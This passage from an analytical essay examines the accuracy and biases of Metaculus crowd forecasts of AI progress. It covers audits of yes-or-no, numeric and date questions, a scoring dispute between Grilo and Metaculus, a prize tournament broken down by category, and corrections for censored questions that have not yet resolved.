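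The lean toward Yes may not have been specific to AI. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon had already found that forecasters on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a more informal site, gave too much probability to Yes on all kinds of subjects, especially when the answer was further away. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the study's fitted line estimates the true frequency as 0.94 times the forecast, minus 1.5 percentage points. Applying that line to the AI questions lowers the expected number of events from 17.5 to 15.8 and raises the chance of 11 or fewer to about 8%. The correction is rough because the study relies mainly on PredictionBook, but it suggests that a general tendency to overestimate Yes accounts for about a quarter of the 6.5 missing events, and that chance could plausibly explain the rest.

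Dillon assumed that the selection of early events, which distorts date questions, did not affect yes-or-no questions. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed that it can. Of 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 35 had resolved early and had scheduled dates that were still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. This makes forecasts look too low, so removing the distortion would probably strengthen Dillon's finding slightly. The effect was probably small on questions that lasted a few months.

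The other problem is that many AI questions were overdue for resolution. After Dillon published, someone who had written many of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, which could have greatly enlarged the sample, but eighteen months later this had not happened. People tend to notice when a predicted event occurs and overlook a deadline that passes without it, so the missing answers may have been mostly No.

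### Numeric ranges that were far too narrow

On the 16 numeric questions, progress was faster than the crowd's median on eight and slower on eight. The four quarters of the crowd's probability distribution, from slowest progress to fastest, held 6, 2, 0 and 8 outcomes. Only two outcomes therefore fell in the middle half, compared with the eight expected if the crowd were calibrated. Both were counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extending a trend.

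If the crowd were calibrated, each outcome would have an even chance of landing in the middle half. The probability that two or fewer of 16 do so is

(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.2%.

The three terms in the numerator are the number of ways to have zero, one and two outcomes inside the range. Such a result would happen by chance about once in 480 attempts, so it is much stronger evidence than the shortfall on the yes-or-no questions.

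Outcomes fell more often in the outer quarters of the forecast distributions than in the middle two, which is evidence of overconfidence rather than of bias toward faster or slower progress. If each outcome is placed at the middle of its quarter, the mean percentile is about 0.53, less than half a standard error from the unbiased 0.5. A moderate bias could still have been missed, because an even split of 16 questions is compatible with a true share of faster-than-forecast outcomes anywhere from 25% to 75%.

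The overconfidence result also holds up against most of the objections that weaken the yes-or-no result. Dillon had to decide which direction counted as faster progress, and treated "faster" and "less safe" as the same thing. Some of those choices are debatable, such as the direction for graphics card prices, which cryptocurrency mining had pushed far outside expectations. But reversing a scale only moves an outcome from one end of the range to the other, so it doesn't change how many outcomes fall near the ends.

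Surprises that affect several questions at once also matter less. If the forecasts are bell curves and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the correlation between one outcome landing inside its range and another doing so is only about 0.015. The probability that two or fewer outcomes land inside their ranges stays below 1%.

Forecasts biased in opposite directions on different kinds of question can also produce a U shape, but the biases would have to be very large here. If forecasts were off by half a standard deviation in one direction on half the questions, and by the same amount in the other direction on the rest, the chance of an outcome falling outside the middle half of its forecast would rise only from 50% to 55%. The observed share was 88%. On a bell curve, a range that contains one outcome in eight is less than a quarter as wide as it would need to be to contain half. Even if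 the true share inside were 38%, the upper end of the 95% interval, the ranges would need to be about a third wider.

A Metaculus researcher later noted the same fault in a discussion of Metaculus's own audit. The researcher wrote that the community prediction had been overconfident on the AI numeric questions with the worst scores, and that extremising had made the Metaculus prediction even more overconfident.

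### Was the crowd close to guessing?

Metaculus displays its scores on a public track record page, and its *Track record improvements* (2018) announced that users could filter the page by date and subject. In March 2023 the writer Vasco Grilo selected the category "Artificial intelligence" and found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237, averaged over the life of each question, compared with 0.126 for all subjects. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random. Grilo also noted that Metaculus had other AI categories, and that the Metaculus prediction scored a much better 0.168 in the "Artificial intelligence" category.

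The following month, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) combined the AI categories and added a simple baseline for comparison. The baseline forecast is (1 + number of Yes answers) / (2 + number resolved), counting only earlier questions that share a category with the new one. If three of ten such questions resolved Yes, the forecast is 4/12, or 33%.

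| Questions (number resolved) | Base-rate rule | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" (46) | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| "AI and Machine Learning" (45) | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| All AI categories (64) | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All subjects (1,735) | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

(Grilo took the scores of the two Metaculus forecasts from the track record page and calculated only those of the base-rate rule, which covered somewhat fewer questions, 56 in the AI categories and 1,372 overall.)

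On 30 May 2023, Metaculus (2023) published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions with a continuous range of answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182. On the continuous questions, their CRPS values were 0.096 and 0.103 respectively, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range.

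Metaculus objected that the figure of 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of its AI questions. That is an overstatement, because 46 of the 64 yes-or-no questions in Grilo's table are in the "Artificial intelligence" category used for that figure. Including the other 18, which must have averaged about 0.15, improves the score. Using all 64 is still the better choice, since the "Artificial intelligence" label doesn't make its questions more relevant than those under "AI and Machine Learning". Grilo made this correction before Metaculus replied.

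Whether 0.207 is "near chance" depends partly on how much luck can move the score. A calibrated forecaster who says 30% scores 0.09 when the event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does, so the score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18. For 64 such questions, the standard error of the average is about 0.023. The crowd beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.043, or just under two standard errors. That lead probably wasn't all luck, but Metaculus went too far in calling luck an untenable explanation. Correlation between the questions would further weaken the case against luck. On 46 questions, 0.237 is statistically indistinguishable from 0.25 or 0.207.

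Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each event happened with exactly the probability that the crowd had given it. The crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, so its actual score of 0.207 is compatible with perfect calibration. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still score at chance, as Anna did in the invented example when she said 50% to everything and scored exactly 0.25. The simulation therefore doesn't support Metaculus's conclusion that nobody could call the crowd near chance.

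Grilo made the crowd's advantage sound smaller than it may be. A score of 0.210 is what someone would get by saying 45.8% on every question that resolved No and 54.2% on every question that resolved Yes, since the square root of 0.210 is 0.458. Grilo argued that replacing 50% with one of those numbers would rarely change a decision. But a calibrated forecaster who says 30% on every question also scores 0.21, and the difference between 30% and 50% would change many decisions. Grilo did concede that the gains on individual questions would be larger than the average suggests.

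The gap of 0.083 between AI and other subjects is much harder to attribute to luck, because it is more than three standard errors. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder. They were not harder for the base-rate rule, which scored almost the same on AI as on everything else. The community prediction improved on that rule by 15% for AI questions and by 49% for all questions. This doesn't refute Metaculus, because questions with the same base rate can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, polls may make an election easy to predict, but nothing comparable exists for an unannounced AI model.

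The Metaculus prediction is better evidence that difficulty was only part of the reason. It used forecasts from the same users on the same AI questions as the plain median, and scored 0.160 in Grilo's table, or 0.182 in Metaculus's own analysis. The users' forecasts therefore contained enough information to produce a better forecast than the median did. Across all subjects, the two methods scored almost the same.

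Timing matters as well, because both sides averaged scores over each question's life, including days when the answer was nearly known. One-tenth of the way through, the community prediction scored 0.226 on AI. In reply to a reader, Grilo also gave scores for the "Artificial intelligence" category at fixed intervals before resolution:

| Time before resolution | Number of questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
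|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The scores of community forecasts made six months or more in advance can fairly be called "close to random", although the samples are tiny. The dispute was therefore partly about which forecasts to count, since someone who consults the site shortly before an event gets a more accurate forecast than someone planning a year ahead.

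The evidence for the crowd is stronger on continuous questions. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 44% better than the baseline, while its score on yes-or-no questions was 17% better than predicting 50% every time. Metaculus estimated a less than 0.1% chance that luck would produce even the baseline score.

The baseline score suggests that question writers did not set ranges so wide that any sensible guess would beat an even spread. If an outcome lies at o on a range from 0 to 1, an even spread gets a CRPS of 1/12 + (o − ½)². An average of 0.172 means that outcomes typically lay about 0.30 of the range away from its centre, as they would if they had been scattered evenly rather than bunched in the middle. The baseline is still undemanding, because it ignores past trends. Extending the latest trend would have been a tougher test, but Metaculus didn't report that comparison.

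Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data and code. The company referred the reader to its public data feed and offered to share the code, which it described as messy and part of a larger project. The numbers don't look flattering, since Metaculus gave its own algorithm a worse score than the one Grilo had copied from the track record page. Grilo's 0.210 for the community prediction also came from that page, so its closeness to 0.207 doesn't independently confirm that figure. Grilo had calculated one score from the underlying forecasts in March, for the "Artificial intelligence" category, and got 0.230 against the page's 0.237. The company's interest is easier to see in its wording, such as its description of a lead of about two standard errors as "far better than 'near chance'".

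### A score that cannot show the lean

None of this settles whether the crowd expected AI progress too early or too late, and a Brier score can fail to reveal such a bias. On Dillon's yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 it should have expected if all its probabilities had been correct. Yet its forecasts were 16 percentage points too high on average.

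The two facts are compatible because of how the actual and expected scores differ. For a forecast p and an outcome o, the actual score minus the expected one is

(o − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose the crowd gives 30% to one group of events and 70% to another, and both forecasts are 16 points too high, so the events happen 14% and 54% of the time. The average difference is −0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064 in the low group, which makes the crowd look underconfident, and −0.16 × −0.4 = +0.064 in the high group, which makes it look overconfident. The two differences cancel. Dillon's separate measure of overconfidence, which uses the same kind of comparison, was also almost zero, at −0.57%.

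The 0.207 in Metaculus's reply also does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. An auditor could have tested those 64 questions for such a lean by counting how many of the events happened, as Dillon did. Metaculus deferred to Dillon's study on this point and noted that too few questions had resolved since the study to show whether its conclusions still held.

Two months later, Prieto returned to part of Dillon's material in an appendix to a study of different questions. Among 34 resolved questions from the AI subdomain, 23 of them yes-or-no, Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction. This contradicts Dillon less than it seems to, because the sample was smaller and Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction at closing, not the community prediction early on.

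### What has followed since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of Metaculus's resolved AI questions since then. The scores in the dispute cover only questions that had resolved by spring 2023, before most of AI companies' current products existed. The track record page is now a somewhat better source for such an audit because, as Lehmann notes, Metaculus adjusts it for events that resolve surprisingly early.

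Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to a later audit, though its main subject is whether AI models' errors have spread to human forecasters. Spiro sorted resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by subject and calculated the average forecast minus outcome. On 16 technology questions that resolved before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the crowd's forecasts averaged 25 points too high. Over the same period, the average for the four other subjects was about 6 points too high. On eight technology questions that resolved later, forecasts averaged 8 points too low.

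This is consistent with the crowd overestimating technological progress before ChatGPT and underestimating it afterwards, but "technology" covers much more than AI, and a Yes does not always mean faster progress. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for expecting too much, but says the change may also be noise or a result of different questions. Each of the 16 early answers moves the average by about 6 points, so the early lean would remain if a couple of them changed. The reversal would disappear if one Yes among the eight later questions had been a No, because the average forecast would have gone from 8 points too low to 4 points too high.

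## The prize tournament on AI progress

One tournament provides more direct evidence on the direction of the crowd's errors. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and in July 2023 Prieto published an analysis of them on the funder's website. The 111 questions had horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. All of these had numerical answers, such as the best score on an image-recognition benchmark or the number of new papers in a field.

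The tournament's home page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, lists a $50,000 prize pool. Of this, $6,500 went to essays and the rest to accurate forecasts in three rounds between December 2020 and April 2021. Prieto presumed that money would make people forecast more carefully. But under the rules in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, questions running beyond about mid-February 2022 did not count towards the prizes, which excluded 23 of the 69 questions.

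Entrants also had to answer every question in a round to qualify, and few did. The leaderboard for the longest-term round of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* lists 76 people, 25 of whom answered 26 questions, the most anyone answered. Much the same few dozen people therefore forecast all the questions, within a few months of each other, so any mistaken belief they shared could affect many questions at once.

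### No lean overall, opposite leans by category

For each question, Prieto calculated an outcome percentile, which is the share of probability that Metaculus's closing prediction placed below the true value. The 69 pooled percentiles did not differ significantly from an even spread, so the crowd appeared to have no bias.

The categories look very different from one another. The means and intervals below are calculated from the percentiles Prieto published for each question. A mean above 0.5 indicates that the crowd underestimated progress.

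| Category | Questions | Outcomes in each quarter of the forecast, slowest to fastest | Mean percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 7, 4, 6, 15 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 |
| Computing power | 10 | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| New papers | 17 | 9, 6, 2, 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3, 4, 3, 0 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| All | 69 | 23, 18, 13, 15 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

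The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the research literature. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but the interval for that result includes 0.5. All 15 outcomes in the fastest quarter were benchmark scores.

Pooling hid this because the two groups were similar in size. The 32 benchmark questions average 0.63 and the other 37 average 0.27, which gives 0.44 overall. That is 1.8 standard errors below 0.5, a slight but not statistically significant lean towards overestimating progress. With 69 questions, Prieto's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.16 for significance, and the largest gap here is about 0.13. The pooled figure also depends heavily on which questions the organisers chose. With the same errors but twice as many benchmark questions as others, the mean would have been 0.51.

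A common correction for testing four categories divides the 5% threshold by four, which gives 1.25%. The results for papers and computing power meet this threshold, with p-values well below 0.1% and about 0.6% respectively, but the benchmark result, at 2.7%, does not. There is stronger evidence for the contrast between categories, since Prieto's regression found each of the other three lower than benchmarks with a p-value below 1%.

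Prieto thought the pattern was consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical impact and the attention it received lagged. Prieto also doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress, and said the results had not been thoroughly vetted.

### How the crowd fell behind on benchmarks

One of the worst misses was on COCO, a test of detecting objects in photographs. Forecasters had to predict the best score in June 2021. When the question closed four months earlier, the crowd put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, barely above the existing record. A new paper reported a record score about a month later, and the question resolved at 58.7. Prieto looked at a chart of past records and saw nothing unusual about the jump. On PASCAL-Context, which tests whether software can label every region of an image, forecasters again seem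 to have anchored on the current record as weeks passed without a new one.

A benchmark record can only rise, so if forecasters are too confident that it won't change, every surprise is faster progress than they predicted. Their overconfidence then looks like a belief in slow progress. Only 10 of the 32 benchmark outcomes landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with the 16 expected from a calibrated crowd, so the forecast ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

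If this explains much of the error, the lean should shrink at longer horizons, where "no change" is a less tempting forecast. It does:

| Question about | Benchmark questions | Mean percentile | Paper-count questions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 0.77 | 6 | 0.34 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.20 |
| February 2023 | 11 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.13 |

The crowd clearly underestimated benchmark scores a few months ahead, but not scores almost two years ahead. The comparison is imperfect because five of the eleven benchmark questions for February 2023 counted only models trained without extra data, which makes records harder to break. Still, there is no sign here that the crowd's error on benchmarks was larger for longer-range forecasts, as one would expect if forecasters had misjudged the underlying rate of progress.

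The pooled results also hide a difference by horizon. Across all categories, the 46 questions that could count towards prizes average 0.49, and the 23 later ones average 0.33. Forecasters overestimated progress on the later questions, although the lack of a prize, a slump in technology shares and slow growth in paper counts could each have contributed.

The 32 benchmark questions also overlap, because they cover only 13 benchmarks, most of them at two or three dates. One strong result on a benchmark can beat the forecast at every date. Averaging the percentiles within each benchmark first gives a mean of 0.62 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.79, which no longer rules out an unbiased crowd.

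That result depends on a single video game. Two questions asked for the best score on Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, by a system without built-in knowledge of it. Nobody improved the score, and both questions resolved at the lowest value they allowed. Both outcomes have a percentile of 0, but this exaggerates the miss on the earlier question, where the crowd had put much of its probability near that limit. The mean for the other 12 benchmarks is 0.67, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.81. There is a good case for leaving the game out, but anyone who does so now already knows how that changes the result.

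The underestimates were also larger for images than for language. The 19 questions on image benchmarks average 0.73, and the 11 on language benchmarks average 0.57. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they show little about how well the crowd would have forecast progress during the surge in language models that followed.

A few of the apparent errors may have come from the questions themselves. On Cityscapes, a benchmark for labelling street scenes, the crowd's forecast stayed below the record listed on Papers with Code, a site that tracked such results, the whole time the question was open. But the question's description and resolution both implied a different record. On a question about WikiText-103, a language benchmark, a rule about how developers had trained their models made the relevant scores hard to find.

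Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked Prieto whether the category differences might be a statistical artefact. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought forecasters might already have learned from the error. That confidence seems reasonable for forecasts up to a year ahead. Metaculus later opened a question on whether the error continued.

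### Papers, chips and share prices

The overestimates in the other categories are statistically stronger, but they are weaker evidence about AI.

Nine of the 17 questions on papers concerned three large fields: computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Their mean percentile is 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the other eight, which covered narrower topics such as AI safety. In the large fields, the crowd expected exponential growth to continue, but growth slowed. For language processing, the median forecast was about 9,600 papers in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted 8,066.

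Slower growth explains the shortfall in papers better than conference schedules do. Prieto suggested that counts over about six months may depend more on those schedules than on underlying growth, but the crowd missed by more on counts covering one or two years, which include whole conference seasons. The slower growth was also a single surprise that affected many questions. The shortfall doesn't mean that AI systems improved more slowly than expected. In the same period, performance on image benchmarks improved faster than the crowd had forecast.

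Six of the ten questions on computing power were about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto pointed out that most of these machines run scientific simulations, and that some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers mainly use. Two of the six were about the United States' share of the total, which isn't clearly connected to faster progress.

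Another two questions were about the performance per dollar of the best graphics card. The crowd expected 69 points per dollar on a standard speed test in January 2022, and the actual figure was 23. Prieto blamed supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which were temporary. Without these two questions, the mean for computing power rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and the top of its interval is 0.48, just below the unbiased value.

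That leaves two questions directly about AI, on the largest amount of computation anyone had used to train a model. Both outcomes were below the crowd's median but inside the middle half of its forecast. (The published percentile for one of them is 0.12, which is inconsistent with the published quartiles. A value of around 0.43 would fit them, and would raise the category's mean to about 0.27.)

Questions about share prices account for most of the lean on economic indicators. The crowd's median forecast was that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, which required growth of about 12% a year. After the slump of 2022, it was worth $1.05 trillion. The crowd made much the same error on a question about a fund of technology shares. The other eight economic questions average 0.46, close to what an unbiased crowd would produce.

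When the crowd expected too much, it often missed by a wide margin. Of the 38 outcomes with a published percentile below 0.5, 14 were below 0.1, compared with about eight for a calibrated crowd. The other 24 were milder misses, although Prieto describes extreme overestimates as more common than milder ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The average log score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the question's range scores 0. With logarithms to base 2, a score of 0.701 means the forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability density of an even spread, and a score of 2.17 means about 4.5 times. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above 0. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance despite the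 prize money, perhaps because the questions were harder or attracted less careful work.

Mühlbacher thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair because many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved. This is unusual on Metaculus, where forecasters can often update until shortly before a question resolves. According to the published horizons, 32 of the 69 questions had a gap of over a year. Mühlbacher preferred to average each score over the time the question was open, but expected this to give broadly similar results. Prieto accepted that the difference in horizons was an important caveat.

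Mühlbacher also warned against reading much into the 70% figure, using the total of two dice as an example. There are 11 possible totals, so an even spread gives each a chance of about 9%. Only the totals from 5 to 9 are more likely than that, and they come up in 24 of the 36 possible rolls. Someone who knows the exact odds therefore beats the even spread only two-thirds of the time. So a figure of 70% is consistent with excellent forecasting but doesn't demonstrate it.

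Mühlbacher also cited Metaculus's own study of 88 numeric AI questions. The study is not fully independent of the tournament, because it included the tournament's questions. The discussion under the study suggests that Prieto's choice of aggregate lowered the score. On numeric AI questions, the community prediction had a log score of 0.969 and the Metaculus prediction 0.842.

A few questions also strongly affect the tournament's mean score. The two on graphics cards scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the mean would be 0.93. Four others raised the mean and account for half of the total score. In each of those four, a benchmark record did not change and the crowd had concentrated its probability near the existing value. The median score, 0.868, is less sensitive to such extremes.

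Prieto found no relationship between a forecast's log score and how far ahead it was made, but the test could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, which over 600 days allows a change of 1.2 in either direction, more than the average score. The test also covered only forecasts made about four months to two years ahead, because the longer-range questions were still open.

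Crowd size made no visible difference either. The questions had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspected that extra people added very little at that size. A larger Metaculus study found better accuracy with more forecasters, but this may be partly because questions that have been open longer have both more forecasters and more information available.

### The earlier AI series

Metaculus had already run AI questions on a separate part of its site. At a Stanford workshop in 2019, Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented a tournament the company was running with the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field. According to the workshop summary, *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), the organisers interviewed people to find 100 questions useful to policymakers, and forecasters made 2,700 predictions between December 2018 and December 2019. The average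 Brier score by then was 0.146, much better than chance. But many questions had not yet resolved, and those that resolve first may be unusually easy.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) included questions from the same part of the site but did not report their results separately. Prieto reported separate results for a series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts took part, and found no bias in its 23 yes-or-no questions or its 11 numeric ones.

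The numeric forecasts averaged a log score of 1.766, far above the later tournament's 0.701. The yes-or-no forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. Prieto's best estimate implies that events given a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but the interval around that estimate just includes perfect calibration.

The tournament had so few questions that only a very large bias would have been detectable. For 11 independent numeric questions, the mean percentile has to differ from 0.5 by about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level, which is more than the lean on benchmark questions in the later tournament. If the 23 yes-or-no forecasts were typically around 30% or 70%, their average error would have to be about 19 points in one direction to be significant. An error of 16 points, as in Dillon's sample, would probably have been missed here.

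## Date questions and the events that have not happened yet

The prize tournament asked for values on fixed days, so each question would resolve however fast AI moved. A question about when something will happen resolves only when the event occurs, and until then an auditor knows only that the date is still in the future. Because of this censoring, the date questions that have resolved are mostly those whose events happened early, and almost any crowd will seem to have underestimated progress on them.

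### How a calibrated crowd comes to look too slow

Suppose a crowd makes perfectly calibrated forecasts, all on the same day, of when 100 hypothetical AI milestones will arrive. It spreads its probability evenly over the next four years for 40 of them, over ten years for another 40, and over thirty years for the remaining 20. An auditor checks the results three years later.

| Crowd's range | Questions | Median | Chance of arrival within three years | Arrived | Arrived before the median |
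|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40 | 2 years | 75% | 30 | 20 |
| 10 years | 40 | 5 years | 30% | 12 | 12 |
| 30 years | 20 | 15 years | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| All | 100 | | | 44 | 34 |

Of the 44 arrivals, 34 came before the crowd's median date. The average arrival was 1.9 years early, and the mean outcome percentile is 0.70. If each arrival had an even chance of coming before its median, the odds of so many early ones would be about 1 in 5,000. Yet the crowd made no error. Of the 56 milestones still open, 40 will arrive after their medians, so the final count will be 50 early and 50 late.

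Resolved questions can even hide an error in the opposite direction. Suppose every milestone takes twice as long as the crowd's forecasts imply. Only 22 milestones then arrive within three years, but 17 of them still arrive before the crowd's median dates, the same 77% as before. Someone who checked only the resolved questions would conclude that the crowd had underestimated progress, when it had overestimated it.

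The repair is to include the open questions. For every question, resolved or not, the auditor takes the probability that the crowd gave to arrival by the day of the audit, adds these up and compares the total with the number of events:

40 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.10 = 44.

That matches the 44 milestones that arrive when the crowd is calibrated. If every milestone takes twice as long, the expected total is still 44 but only 22 arrive. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 4.2, so chance could hardly explain the gap.

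The auditor has to use old forecasts for this, because a crowd that keeps its forecast current shifts probability to later dates as each day passes without the event. Its latest forecast on an open question therefore gives no chance to any date before today. This shift also moves the median later. On one of the ten-year milestones, the median starts at five years, but if nothing has happened after three, a calibrated crowd's median is six and a half years from the start. A forecast date that keeps moving later is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the crowd was too optimistic.

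### Forty-one dates in Dillon's audit

Dillon's 2021 audit found that fewer events had happened than the crowd forecast on yes-or-no questions. It also covered 41 date questions. Seven had resolved, six of them before the crowd's median date and five of those before its lower quartile. Dillon recognised the selection problem and also counted how many of the 41 the crowd had expected to resolve by the time of the audit.

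| Crowd's chance of arrival by the audit | Questions | Expected arrivals | Actual arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |

The expected numbers of arrivals are ranges because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast, the dates by which the crowd gave a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival. If the audit fell between the first two dates, the crowd's probability could have been anywhere between 25% and 50%. On the 11 questions where the crowd gave at least a 25% chance of arrival by the audit, it expected at least 5.75 arrivals, and four occurred.

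That shortfall may be due to chance. If every probability was at the bottom of its band, a calibrated crowd would see four or fewer arrivals about 20% of the time. If every probability was in the middle of its band, that would happen 3% of the time. According to comments on one of the questions rated at least 75%, Metaculus perhaps should have resolved it already. Counting it would make five arrivals, and with probabilities at the bottom of each band, a calibrated crowd would see five or fewer 43% of the time.

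The other 30 questions are harder to use. Three of them resolved, which is too many if the crowd typically gave them 1% and too few if it gave them 20%. Across all 41 questions, the expected number is between 5.75 and 16 and the actual number was seven, so the full comparison cannot show whether the crowd expected events too early or too late. Date ranges that were too narrow, a fault Dillon found on the numeric questions, would also produce a result in which too few of the likely events happened and some of the others happened unexpectedly.

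Counting only resolved questions explains why six of the seven events arrived early. Four of the seven had median dates that were still in the future at the time of the audit, so they could only have been early. A fairer comparison uses every question whose median date had already passed, of which there were also seven. Two of these events arrived before the median, one arrived after it, and four had still not happened. If the crowd were calibrated, two or fewer of seven events would arrive early about 23% of the time, so this is at most very weak evidence that the crowd overestimated progress.

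### Milestones in two surveys of researchers

A survey of AI researchers gives a similar picture with better data. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked authors from two leading conferences when AI would reach milestones such as writing a bestselling novel. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) compares the answers with those from a 2016 survey of a similar group. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three stated probabilities or years, then combined the curves to get a probability for every date rather than just a band.

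By 1 January 2022, AI had reached two of the milestones from the 2016 survey. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in 2019, about two years before the researchers' median date. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, while the researchers' median date was late 2033. Anyone who looked only at these two milestones would conclude that researchers had greatly underestimated progress.

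The count over all the milestones leans the other way:

| Survey | Milestones expected by January 2022 | 95% interval | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

One missed forecast was that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which both groups expected to happen first. The median forecast in 2016 was mid-2020.

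Neither gap is statistically significant, and the two rows are not independent, because Agent57's result counts in both. The 2016 row is also slightly unfair to the researchers. That survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning a well-funded lab could reach it within a year if it chose to, but the count includes only milestones that somebody had reached and published. Zhang and colleagues thought several other milestones might already be feasible. They changed the 2019 question to ask about public achievement, partly to make it easier to resolve.

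The answer also depends on the date when the milestones are counted. One milestone was doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The median forecast from 2019 was 29 years earlier than the one from 2016, so the 2016 median cannot have been before 2048. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. The 2016 median was therefore more than 20 years too late. But this is another milestone chosen because it was reached, and a fair update would recount the whole list.

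### Using the open questions more fully

A count on a single day doesn't show how close each forecast came. An event that happens a week after the audit counts the same as one that is decades away. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, makes better use of the dates. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends with many patients still alive. They don't know when those patients will die, but they know each survived at least until the trial ended.

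An auditor can apply the same idea to forecasts by placing every question on the crowd's own probability scale. If a milestone arrived on the date by which the crowd had given it a 20% chance, it goes at 20%. If a milestone is still open and the crowd had given it a 30% chance by today, it has survived to 30%, and nobody knows where it will end up. The auditor then moves up the scale, dividing the arrivals in each stretch by the number of questions still under observation. Each open question drops out at the point it has reached. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, and it gives the following for the 100 invented milestones:

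| Stretch of the crowd's probability | Questions under observation | Arrivals | Share arriving in this stretch | Total arrived by its end | Total if events take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% to 30% | 72 | 16 | 22% | 30% | 15% |
| 30% to 75% | 28 | 18 | 64% | 75% | 37.5% |

After the first stretch, 10 milestones have arrived and 18 open ones from the thirty-year group drop out, which leaves 72. Sixteen of those arrive in the next stretch. The share that has not arrived falls to 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.70, so 30% have arrived by the point where the crowd predicted 30%. For a calibrated crowd, the two figures match at every point on the scale. In the last column, events happen only half as often as the crowd predicted, an error that was not visible at all in the resolved questions alone.

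Dillon's bands are too coarse to give an exact figure, but between 22% and 46% of the events had happened by the crowd's median date, depending on where in each band the open questions fell. Both figures are below 50%, as they would be if the crowd had overestimated progress, but so few events had happened that chance could easily explain either one.

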